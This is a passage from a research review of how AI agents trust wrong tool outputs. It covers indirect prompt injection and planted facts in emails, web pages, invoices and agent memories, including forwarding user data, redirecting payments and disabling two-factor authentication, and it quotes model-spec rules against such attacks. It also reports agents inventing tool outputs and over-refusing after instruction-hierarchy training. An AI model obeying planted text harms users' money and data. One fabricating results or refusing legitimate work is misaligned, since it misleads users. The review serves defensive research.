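The failure is one of several breakdowns in procedure, along with repetition and excessive speculation. In runs with tools, Llama 3.2 and the two Qwen 3 models had these problems far more often than Llama 3.3 and Command R+, the two largest models.

Runs with pretend outputs were less than a third as likely as other runs to trace a path that existed in the system. Pretend outputs were less consistently linked to naming the wrong cause. When the agent planned everything first, runs with pretend outputs were much less likely than other runs to name the right cause, but 68.6% of them also had an execution error, such as reaching the step limit. When the agent worked one step at a time, only 7.4% of them had such an error, and they named the right cause more often than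 other runs.

The agents could probably guess the cause from the alerts, which were already in the prompt. Working one step at a time, the smaller Qwen 3 model explored the map in only 23.4% of runs. On one of the two datasets, its three guesses included the right location 43% of the time, compared with 48% for Llama 3.3. But it gave at least one valid path for how the fault had spread only 2% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama 3.3. An engineer who checked only the named component would therefore find the small model nearly as good as the large one.

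### Real systems taken for simulations

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real tool output as part of a test. This doesn't make the output any less reliable, so the main danger is that the agent could delete records or send messages in the belief that nobody will be affected.

An agent can't determine from an output's format whether it is real or simulated, because developers build stand-ins to match the real tools. It also can't rely on how realistic the data looks, since live systems often contain test accounts and the stand-ins in *MCP-Persona* contain real posts. An agent may also have both kinds of tool, as in Gecko's airline tests, where lookups reached an actual database but bookings did not.

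When an action could do a lot of damage, being fairly sure that it is only simulated is not enough. An agent that is 99% sure it is working in a simulation should still ask the developer, who knows which system is connected, before taking an action that would do £10,000 of damage to a live system.

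## Planted instructions and planted facts in tool outputs

The wrong outputs described so far came mostly from faults, or from researchers imitating faults, but a tool output can also be wrong because somebody wants to mislead the agent. Anyone who can write text that a tool will return can plant an instruction or a false claim in it. Developers have written detailed rules about planted instructions and train their models to resist them, but these defences do much less against planted facts.

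### Who can write into a tool output

| Writer | Route to the agent | Possible instruction | Possible false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Search or browsing | Include this link in your answer | A wrong maximum dose |
| Sender of an email | Inbox tool | Forward the user's messages | A false account number |
| Provider of a tool | The tool's own replies | Use our other tool as well | An inflated rating for the provider's product |
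| Another agent | Its report | Skip the next check | The check has already passed |

Planting instructions in this way is usually called indirect prompt injection. The user's request is harmless and the attack arrives in material that the agent retrieves, whereas in direct prompt injection the user writes the malicious text. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, gives a typical definition, in which the attacker adds malicious instructions δ to ordinary content *C*, so the agent reads *C* ⊕ δ. The attacker aims to take over the agent's choice of tool calls, but cannot change the agent, the developer's instructions or the tools. A dishonest tool provider would have more power than this.

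The definition doesn't cover a false claim that contains no instruction. A defence could therefore stop every attack it does cover and have no effect on planted facts.

Planted instructions and planted facts can produce exactly the same harm. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions. It distinguishes instructions that change which actions an agent takes from those that change only the details of an action or the wording of an answer. In two of its examples, an agent reads an invoice. The table adds a planted fact and some invented amounts to these examples, for an invoice whose true total is £1,200.

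| What the attacker does to the invoice | Result if the agent is fooled | Does ignoring instructions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to pay it | An unauthorised payment | Yes |
| Adds an instruction to report the total as £200 | The user reads £200 | Yes |
| Changes the printed total to £200 | The user reads £200 | No |

### What developers tell their models

The current version of OpenAI's rules dates from October 29, 2026, when the company published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Instructions in tool outputs still have no authority by default. According to *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, from the French technology site Clubic, ChatGPT should by default ignore instructions slipped into a web page or document.

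The October 2025 version made this a root-level rule, so developers and users could delegate authority to a particular source but could not switch the rule off. When a tool output contained an instruction, OpenAI wanted the model to choose between four responses:

- ignore it if it clearly has nothing to do with the task
- follow it if the user clearly intended it and the risk is low
- ask the user if it might be intended but could have serious side effects
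- otherwise make a best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the answer

The model also had to consider where the text came from. A file of directions for coding agents in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This ranking only makes sense for instructions, because if it applied to facts too, there would be little point in searching the web.

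OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command, a ranking of sources, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. The ranking doesn't help a model decide which of two web pages has the right date.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies less on fixed rules and mostly explains what Claude should weigh when making a judgement. Its position on instructions in tool results is still similar to OpenAI's. The constitution's advice to trust established tools more than unreliable websites is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't help much when a normally reliable source contains one planted falsehood.

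### Training models to ignore planted instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source, a method they called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's message ranked highest, the user's next and tool outputs lowest. The training examples contained instructions from different sources that were either compatible or in conflict. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to respond as if the lower one weren't there. To simplify, the researchers assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool results. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types absent from its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

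That simplification doesn't suit agents that have to complete tasks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to confirm an action by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this instruction cannot finish the task. In the paper's formal setup, a task succeeds only if a check of the final state confirms that the user's request was fulfilled. An agent that ignores all instructions in tool outputs can therefore fail the task even if it resists every attack.

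The model therefore has to work out which instructions are legitimate. This often depends on facts, so even a defence concerned only with instructions needs some judgement about what is true. For example, entering the code is sensible only if the site is the one the user wanted and not a dangerous copy.

### How agents resist planted instructions

A low success rate for attacks doesn't necessarily mean that agents recognise them. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) examined injections that reached an agent but failed. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of them and explicitly refused only 0.7%. The study's only other category is unsuccessful attempts, which implies that GPT-4o tried to do what the attacker wanted in the remaining 18%. GPT-5.4 did better, ignoring 66.8% and refusing 33.2%. These percentages cover only failed attacks, so they don't show how many attacks succeeded.

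An agent may ignore a planted instruction simply because it is irrelevant to the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls this incidental bypass, as opposed to principled rejection, in which the agent recognises the instruction as illegitimate and declines it. For example, an agent looking up today's meetings might ignore a request to forward data because it is unrelated to that task.

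Principled rejection and incidental bypass are hard to tell apart from a model's output. In the study's own example of principled rejection, a Claude Haiku model ran an audit tool whose output contained an instruction to raise someone's permissions. The model reported that the audit was complete and needed no action, and never mentioned the instruction. That could just as well be incidental bypass, and the study acknowledges that its measure of resistance combines the two.

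The distinction matters because an attacker can make an instruction more relevant. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies malicious entries in agents' stored memories, found that a hidden goal in a model's context was much more effective when it was close in meaning to the user's request. GPT-5.5 used the hidden goal in 54.0% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 42.0%, and both were among the more resistant models.

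Where the text appears also affects whether an agent follows it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a project's documentation, such as a README file, 2.6 times as often on average as the same instruction elsewhere. Coding agents are supposed to follow a project's documentation, so this isn't entirely a mistake, but an attacker who can edit the documentation can exploit that trust.

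### Repeating a fact while ignoring instructions

An agent that ignores irrelevant content can still be misled by a planted fact that answers the user's question. If the agent has searched for the maximum dose of a drug, a false maximum dose is relevant to its search.

GPT-5.4 repeated about half of the plausible search errors in the Seoul experiment, and a single false document misled it on most of the *DRNOISE* tasks it had previously solved. Neither experiment relied on planted instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but GPT-5.4 still often accepts planted facts, whatever that training taught it about planted instructions.

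These figures cannot show whether GPT-5.4 is more vulnerable to facts than to instructions, because the tasks differ too much. *Hidden in Memory* comes closer to covering both in one study, since it considers hidden goals and invented facts about the user. It finds that models often treat made-up health conditions, religious practices or financial circumstances as genuine requirements. A user could then keep getting advice tailored to an illness they don't have. However, the study is not a controlled comparison of an instruction with a fact.

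A better experiment would plant the same wrong answer in the same tool output in two forms. One version would tell the agent to report a maximum dose of 8 grams, and the other would just state that the maximum is 8 grams. If training on authority affects only how the model treats instructions, the first version should become less effective and the second should work almost as well as before. If the training makes the model rely less on the whole tool output, both should become less effective. The researchers would then need a third version with the correct dose to test whether the model had also become less likely to use correct information.

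Models can sometimes reject a planted claim without outside evidence. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, the model must classify a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". The note is a claim rather than an instruction. The model should still classify the comment as spam, which it can do because the advertisement is in the text. When a bank account number or laboratory value is false, the text usually doesn't reveal it.

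### Why ignoring instructions still limits the harm

A defender of the current approach can reply that planted instructions are much more dangerous than planted facts. They let the attacker pick an action that has nothing to do with the user's request, such as forwarding private emails when the user asked for a summary. If the agent never follows instructions in tool outputs, a false fact can make the summary wrong but cannot directly make the agent send anything.

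This is a good argument for agents that only answer questions, and it holds to some extent for agents that act. Suppose the user's request amounts to a rule that assigns an action to each possible fact. An attacker who controls the reported fact can get the agent to take any action the rule assigns, but no others. If the user says "order more paper when stock falls below 20 boxes", someone who falsifies the stock count can cause or prevent an order but cannot make the agent forward emails.

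But the attacker can still choose among the actions the rule allows, and a vague request allows many. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" could reasonably lead to a payment, a cancelled appointment or a deleted file, depending on the claims in the emails. Protection therefore depends on a narrow request as well as on the agent's refusal to follow planted instructions.

### When the action depends on the fact

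A false claim about how to achieve the user's goal can work almost exactly like an instruction. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether they qualify for a tax credit and gives their income and social security number. The agent finds a web page that recommends an instant eligibility check at a URL that includes both numbers. OpenAI wants the agent to keep looking for a more legitimate source, and describes visiting the URL as blindly following embedded instructions. But the attacker could replace the recommendation with a plain statement that the site checks eligibility instantly, and the agent would still have a reason to visit the URL, because the user asked about eligibility.

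Agents cannot ignore all such claims, because ordinary documentation consists largely of statements about what actions do. They have to consider whether each claim is credible and what would happen if it were false. In the tax example, the address would expose personal data even if the eligibility check worked.

False claims about permission are also awkward because the agent uses them to decide who has authority. "The finance director approved this transfer yesterday" is a factual claim, but believing it could remove the agent's reason to stop. Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic training text, older than the published constitution, that tells Claude to be sceptical of claimed contexts or permissions in requests from automated systems. A sensible agent would look for the approval in a system the sender cannot edit.

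Even real permission to follow a source can become unsafe if someone changes the source afterwards. Both the 2025 Spec and Clubic's account of the current one include a user who asks the agent to apply new security rules from a company wiki. The page includes orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the agent to ask the user before changing anything, even though the user told it to follow the page. These orders are blatant, and an attacker who instead swapped one approved email address for another might well get past the same agent.

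Users can partly decide how cautious the agent is. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision made controlling side effects a user-level principle. OpenAI's scheme lets users explicitly override principles at that level.

Payments show the problem clearly because a single false fact can send the money to somebody else's account, even though the agent pays an invoice as the user asked. In an example from Clubic's account of the current Spec, a user allows ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, but ChatGPT must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Clubic notes that fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by asking for such a change.

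The rule makes sense even if most changes are honest. Suppose 1% of invoices contain a genuine change of bank details and 0.1% a fraudulent one. The details are then right on 99.9% of all invoices, but on only about 91% of those with new details. The expected loss from paying a $4,000 invoice with new details is about $364, far more than a phone call costs. An agent that relied on the overall accuracy of its invoices would miss this risk, because fraudsters choose which invoices to falsify.

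The rule cannot help with the first invoice from a new supplier, because the agent has no earlier details to compare it with. Calling the supplier helps only if the phone number comes from a source other than the invoice, since anyone who changed the account number there could have changed the phone number too.

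## Presentation, prompts and labels that change deference

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose how to present tool outputs to it, what to write about them in the prompt and how to label them. Researchers have tested all of these choices and found mostly small effects. Some changes that make agents less likely to accept wrong outputs also make them worse at using correct ones.

### The same result from a tool or from a user

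Yang and colleagues gave six of their models plausible errors in three ways. In the first, the agent called the tool, as in their main test. In the second, the user's message contained the material after a phrase such as "Here's what I found online:". In the third, the material appeared under the heading "Context:", as in many systems that fetch documents before the model answers. Each cell gives the adoption rate, then the override rate.

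| How the material arrived | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a tool call | 75.4%, 66.7% | 39.0%, 26.0% | 40.2%, 39.4% |
| From the user | 77.4%, 71.1% | 36.7%, 25.6% | 1.8%, 0.2% |
| Under a context header | 82.7%, 78.9% | 37.4%, 27.1% | 3.8%, 1.5% |

The models accepted a wrong number from a code executor about twenty times as often as the same kind of number from a user. For the other two tools, moving the material out of the tool call made little difference or made things worse. Moving it also reduced accuracy by about 4 points when the search results were correct, perhaps because the model could no longer run a second query.

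The code result is the largest effect in the study, but the channel may not have caused most of it, because tool access changed too. Agents with the executor were told to "Use the tool to solve the problem", while models without it were told "Solve the problem yourself". Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt for the user and context versions of the search test. If they did the same for arithmetic, the models were told to do the sum themselves and so had their own answer to compare with the number.

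The models seem to have used the user's number. They got about 97% of the problems right when it was correct, compared with about 86% when they had no number. They probably checked their own working against it and rejected the number when the two disagreed.

Having access to tools can make a model more likely to follow planted instructions. In *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), attacks on GPT-OSS 120B succeeded 47.3% of the time when delivered through a tool and 12.2% of the time in a chat without tools. When the model had tools in the chat, the chat attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time, so most of the apparent effect of the channel disappeared.

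*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that nine models accepted wrong answers less often from a user than from a tool. Calling the tool a calculator or a Python interpreter made little difference. The user's wording mattered much more, and users were more persuasive when they described a computation. A developer who pastes tool results into user messages could therefore lose this protection against wrong answers by adding "I ran this and got 21".

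Text from tools may also influence a model without the model saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) planted hints about a user's preferences in material such as emails and profiles. In 74 of 75 comparisons, models followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning more often when it came through a tool than when it came from the user.

### Instructions to compare, verify and disclose

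Yang and colleagues then left the tools in place and added one instruction to the prompt:

- **Compare:** check the result against prior knowledge and the limits of the task, and base the answer on that comparison.
- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with prior knowledge or the task, make one substantially different check that looks for independent evidence against it.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user about the competing claims, which one the answer uses and why.

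Each cell gives accuracy when the tool was correct, then the adoption rate when it returned a plausible error.

| Tool | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2%, 75.4% | 90.9%, 67.6% | 94.2%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1%, 39.0% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 66.4%, 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8%, 40.2% | 100.0%, 31.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% | 99.9%, 38.6% |

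The compare instruction reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it made agents rely on their own knowledge even when that knowledge was poor. Qwen3 30B gets only 42.3% of questions right from memory, yet the instruction lowered its accuracy with correct search results from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also saw the planted answer on only about half of the questions, down from 90%, so it was probably answering many of them without a useful search.

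For search, the compare instruction isn't worth using unless the tool is very unreliable. On questions where the agent saw the error both with and without the instruction, the instruction cut adoption of the error by 5.3 points, but it also cut accuracy by 3.3 points when the tool's results were correct. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if the tool gave plausible wrong values in more than 38% of cases (3.3 divided by 8.6, the sum of the two effects). For arithmetic, where the models can do most of the work themselves, the instruction caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

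The verify instruction gave the best balance because it applies only when the agent sees a conflict, and then tells the agent to gather more evidence rather than rely on memory. Correct results seldom cause a conflict, so accuracy barely changed for search and code and rose slightly for the sub-agent.

Its gain in search was still small. Adoption of the errors fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, or by 4.0 points when comparing the same questions. This was partly because of the test, in which a follow-up search usually found the same planted answer. A second search that reached an unaffected source might help more. But an agent can't notice a conflict with something it doesn't know, and adoption fell less for fast-changing facts (80.3% to 77.6%) than for facts that never change (72.6% to 66.5%).

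The averages also hide large differences between models. With the code executor, the verify instruction cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma 4 31B's at about 20%. In search, it had no measurable effect on either model, and most of the gain came from GPT-OSS 20B, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3 30B. Developers should therefore test the instruction on the model and tool they plan to use.

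The disclose instruction had the smallest effect on adoption, and for the sub-agent and code executor the change could be due to chance. But adoption is an unfair measure of this instruction, because an answer that gives the wrong value with a warning still counts as adoption. A warning may be enough for a user who can check the value.

### Source names and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues also added a source name or a reliability rating to every wrong search result and told the agent to consider this label when choosing an answer. The labels were unrelated to the text's actual source.

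| Label on the wrong results | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| No label and no instruction | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability Low | 70.3% |
| Reliability High | 74.9% |

The first row is a poor baseline for judging a label's effect, because those agents also lacked the instruction to consider labels. That instruction may have made some models more careful whatever the label said. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, adopted 81.4% of the errors in the first row but 69.8% when the same kind of result was labeled as coming from Wikipedia.

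The Low and High groups had the same instruction, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label. Agents adopted errors marked Low less often than errors marked High, by 4.6 points in the table and 4.4 points on matched questions (95% interval 2.9 to 5.9). The difference appeared in all six models. The effect is modest, since agents told that a result had low reliability still repeated it 70.3% of the time.

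Numerical labels had less effect than verbal ones. On matched questions, adoption was 2.3 points higher at a stated reliability of 0.95 than at 0.10, and the difference wasn't significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Source names had little effect. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none had a significant effect on average, so a provider who adds a reliability field but leaves the prompt unchanged shouldn't expect much effect.

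The experiment may understate what labels can do. Every result for a question had the same label, so an agent that distrusted one result had no higher-rated result to use instead. But Yang and colleagues labelled only wrong results, so they did not measure how often a Low label makes an agent reject a correct one.

### Do models use a stated error rate?

Bayes' rule gives an exact standard for numerical labels. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The likelihood ratio for the option it picks is:

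*r* ÷ ((1 − *r*) / 3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.25 the ratio is 1, because the source is only guessing. At 0.95 it is 57. At 0.05 it is about 0.16, so an option should become less likely when the source chooses it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, 2026) compared this standard with the behaviour of two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without a suggested answer. By that standard, raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested option by about 360, but on average it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models still moved towards the suggestion when the source was described as never right.

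The models became much less likely to choose an option when the prompt ruled it out directly, for example by telling them that "a professor" said the answer was not C. They seem to have failed to treat a low accuracy figure as a reason for doubt. A warning not to trust a retrieved passage also weakened its influence without removing it. Telling a model plainly what to do with an unreliable value may therefore work better than giving it an accuracy percentage, at least for small models.

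Larger models vary a great deal in how often they defer to a wrong answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told four models that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular option, which was in fact wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the claim.

| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
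|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma used the number, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely did. GPT-5.4's rates aren't necessarily a fault, since a model that is sure of its answer should mostly keep it. Qwen's are harder to defend, because it followed a source that is usually wrong as readily as one that is usually right. Ravikiran and Vohra had the models answer without extended reasoning, though such reasoning might have helped them use the number.

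Some descriptions of the source had a stronger effect than a number. On average, the models switched in 41.1% of cases when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option and in 12.5% when "most people" had. An unearned label such as "expert-reviewed" could therefore do real harm. Neither study used tool outputs labelled this way, apart from Guo and colleagues' imitations of retrieved passages, so the results may not fully apply to agents.

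### Pasting a report in or leaving it in a file

Many agent programs save long tool outputs to a file, and the agent opens the parts it wants. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. Agents ran PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The agent either received the program's report directly in its context or received a table of contents and had to open the report itself.

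| Model | Report pasted in | Report in a file | Difference in points over all runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 87.3% | −0.6 (−3.8 to 2.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.1% | 91.8% | −0.5 (−3.8 to 3.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 0.2 (−5.5 to 5.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 57.0% | −7.9 (−14.9 to −0.9) |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% | 57.0% | −11.3 (−18.0 to −4.9) |

The accuracy columns show one main run each, so they don't exactly match the differences. Only GPT-5.1's loss remains significant after correcting for testing five models. But on 131 questions, Zhang and colleagues also stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation and continued from that point both with the report pasted in and with it in a file. GPT-5.2 got 71.2% right with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file. The simulation was identical, so the difference must come from how the report was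 delivered.

To find where the loss arose, they reran all 11,007 simulations and checked whether each agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it. GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about equally often either way (65.0% and 62.5%). Once it had seen the value, it gave the right answer 95.3% of the time with the report pasted in, but 82.4% with the report in a file.

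The agents often read a different file instead of the report. PHREEQC can also write chosen values, with more digits than the report gives, to a second file that the agent sets up. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 never opened the report, cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750. When the report was in a file, the three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

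Zhang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of runs in which the agent saw none of the report.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3%, 57.0% | 53.8%, 48.7% |
| Explain how to round | 59.5%, 55.1% | 56.6%, 45.9% |
| Name the report as the file to trust | 66.8%, 0% | 61.7%, 1.6% |
| Paste in reports of up to 100,000 characters | 67.9%, 5.3% | 61.8%, 1.1% |

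Telling agents which file to use also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%. Telling them how to round didn't help, even though rounding was the visible mistake. But the file instruction was tailored to the test, because it also explained that values in the other files could match a neighbouring option.

The lost marks exaggerate the practical harm, since a pH of 2.750 is as good as 2.751 for most purposes. The choice of file matters more, because an agent with two versions of a result may not use the one its developer considers authoritative, and its accuracy may not reveal this. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs with no net loss of accuracy. Developers can check by logging which file the agent reads before it answers.

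### What a labelled tool output could look like

Here is an invented result from a patient-record query, with the information that a bare "4.1" would leave out.

```
result:      potassium 4.1 mmol/L
source:      hospital laboratory system, main record of blood results
measured:    2026-10-06 07:40
retrieved:   2026-10-07 09:15
status:      CACHED (options: live, cached, simulated)
reliability: LOW as a guide to the current value
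error rate:  30 of 120 cached values checked last month differed
             from the live record by more than 0.3 mmol/L
```

The evidence for these fields is uneven.

| Field | Support |
|---|---|
| Source | Some evidence for saying which of several outputs is authoritative, from Zhang and colleagues. Names such as Reuters or Reddit did little in search. |
| Times of measurement and retrieval | Only sensible. None of these experiments tested timestamps, but an agent cannot otherwise tell that a value is a day old. |
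| Live, cached or simulated | Only sensible. None of them tested a status label, but only the developer knows which system is connected. |
| Reliability in words | Some evidence, from the comparison of Low with High by Yang and colleagues, provided the prompt tells the agent to consider it. |
| Known error rate | Mixed evidence. Some models use such figures, and others barely respond. |

The error rate is still worth recording, because an ordinary program can apply it exactly even if the model doesn't. The rate should apply to the same kind of query, and "unknown" is better than a guess. A simulated value should have no error rate, because a low one would make the value look measured.

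The rule for using the labels belongs in the developer's prompt, since instructions inside tool outputs have no authority by default. It could say: "Consider the source, time, status and reliability of each result. Never base a dose on a cached or simulated value. Request a live one." This wording states the consequence, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the figure 30 in 120.

The developer's program should write the labels itself, after the tool returns. If a web page or an uploaded letter can supply its own "reliability: HIGH" label, an attacker can too. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could control the labels. It also argues that reliability ratings shouldn't decide whether a claim is true, partly because people can reasonably dispute the ratings.

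## Training, steering and checks outside the model

Prompts and labels don't change the model itself. Yang and colleagues also retrained several models to resist wrong search results, and found that most methods barely helped or made the models worse at using correct results. Other researchers have trained an agent to learn which of two tools to trust, or have added separate programs that decide what the agent reads and check what it claims.

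### Training on wrong search results

Yang and colleagues tried five methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate good examples, in this case 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- **Fine-tuning with recovery examples** adds 64 runs in which a model resisted a wrong result and still succeeded.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same wrong result, and makes the model more likely to write the one that resists it. There were 327 pairs.
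- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones, whether or not the search results were correct.
- **On-policy distillation** has a student model write its own answers, and trains it to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token.

The first four methods were tested on three models, using 418 search questions that were not in the training data. The first row shows accuracy with correct results, then how often the models adopted plausible errors. The other rows show how each method changed those two figures, in points.

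| Training | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8%, 83.1% | 94.5%, 68.8% | 95.5%, 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference optimisation | −1.7, −4.7 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Preference optimisation was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models. It cut adoption by at most 4.7 points, and the reductions for GPT-OSS and Gemma could be due to chance. Plain fine-tuning lowered Gemma's adoption rate by more, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 7.2 points.

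Fine-tuning may have done so badly partly because Qwen3 30B generated all the training examples. The other two models, which had to imitate Qwen's way of searching and answering, lost 3.6 to 11 points of accuracy, while Qwen lost about 1 to 2.

Distillation had the worst effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 4 12B, with wrong results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the training examples. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The 80% version repeated the planted error on only about 18% of all questions, compared with 68% before training, but mostly because it was no longer getting useful search results. It saw the error on only 91 of the 418 questions, down from 359.

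Adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to verify, worked at least as well as preference optimisation for two of the three models. On matched questions, the instruction cut adoption of search errors by 6.2 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-OSS. Neither approach did much for Gemma. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different search settings. The training sets were also small, and preference optimisation might do better with more data, but developers should probably try the instruction first.

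### Why rewarding right answers need not teach scrutiny

It may seem odd that reinforcement learning didn't help, since a model that repeats a planted error earns nothing. The reason probably lies in how the method learns. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and the method compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

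Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all four answers repeat the error, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from their rewards. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong in 41% of groups. The true share is probably higher, because a model's answers to the same question tend to agree.

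The mix of training data also favoured trusting the search results. Each of the 452 training questions appeared once with correct results and once with corrupted ones. The corrupted versions were split evenly between plausible errors, unrelated answers, inventions, and a mixture of one plausible error with four correct results, so only about 113 examples had a plausible error in every result. Even for a model that could identify the other three kinds, plausible, unanimous results would be correct in 452 of 565 cases, or 80%. By Bayes' rule, the model should keep following such results unless it assigns another answer a probability above 80%.

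The reward also gives a model no incentive to express doubt, because saying "I couldn't confirm this" scores 0, the same as repeating the error without a warning.

### What a probe can detect

Training may be difficult, but the models do seem to process correct and wrong results differently. Yang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text). They recorded the activations just after the code executor returned its first result, before the model wrote anything else, and compared runs in which the model accepted a correct number with runs in which it accepted a corrupted one.

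The probe distinguished corrupted runs from correct ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random corrupted run above a random correct one, was 0.997 for Qwen3 30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B (0.5 is chance). The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but the models still answered with the wrong number. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen's reasoning often mentioned a conflict before the model repeated the error.

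However, the probe may have detected features of these particular errors rather than incorrectness in general. All the errors came from the same rescaling and sign-flipping, so the probe could have relied on a wrong sign, an implausible size, or perhaps extra decimal places left by the rescaling. It might miss errors from a code executor that fails in some other way.

The test also used arithmetic, where a model can often estimate the answer itself. If a search returns a false date for an event the model knows nothing about, its activations could at most reveal that the text looks suspicious, not that the date is wrong. Before using a probe as an alarm, a developer would have to test it on naturally occurring errors from each tool.

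### Steering the model towards doubt

If a model's activations differ after corrupted and correct results, adding that difference during a run might make the model more sceptical. This is called activation steering. Yang and colleagues measured the average difference on 200 problems, then added it, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model worked on 100 other problems.

| Model | Strength | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, wrong results | Accuracy, wrong results | No usable answer, wrong results |
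|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% | 0% |
| | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% | 0% |
| | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% | 0% |
| | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% | 23% |
| | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% | 27% |
| | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% | 41% |

Weak steering helped Qwen. For GPT-OSS, full-strength steering cut adoption by 15 points, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose by 18 points, so the model was probably failing more often rather than checking more carefully. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction, at a strength of −0.5, raised its accuracy with wrong results from 17% to 36% but hardly changed its adoption rate. The same steering raised Qwen's adoption rate to 83%. The steering direction therefore can't simply represent "distrust this number" in every model.

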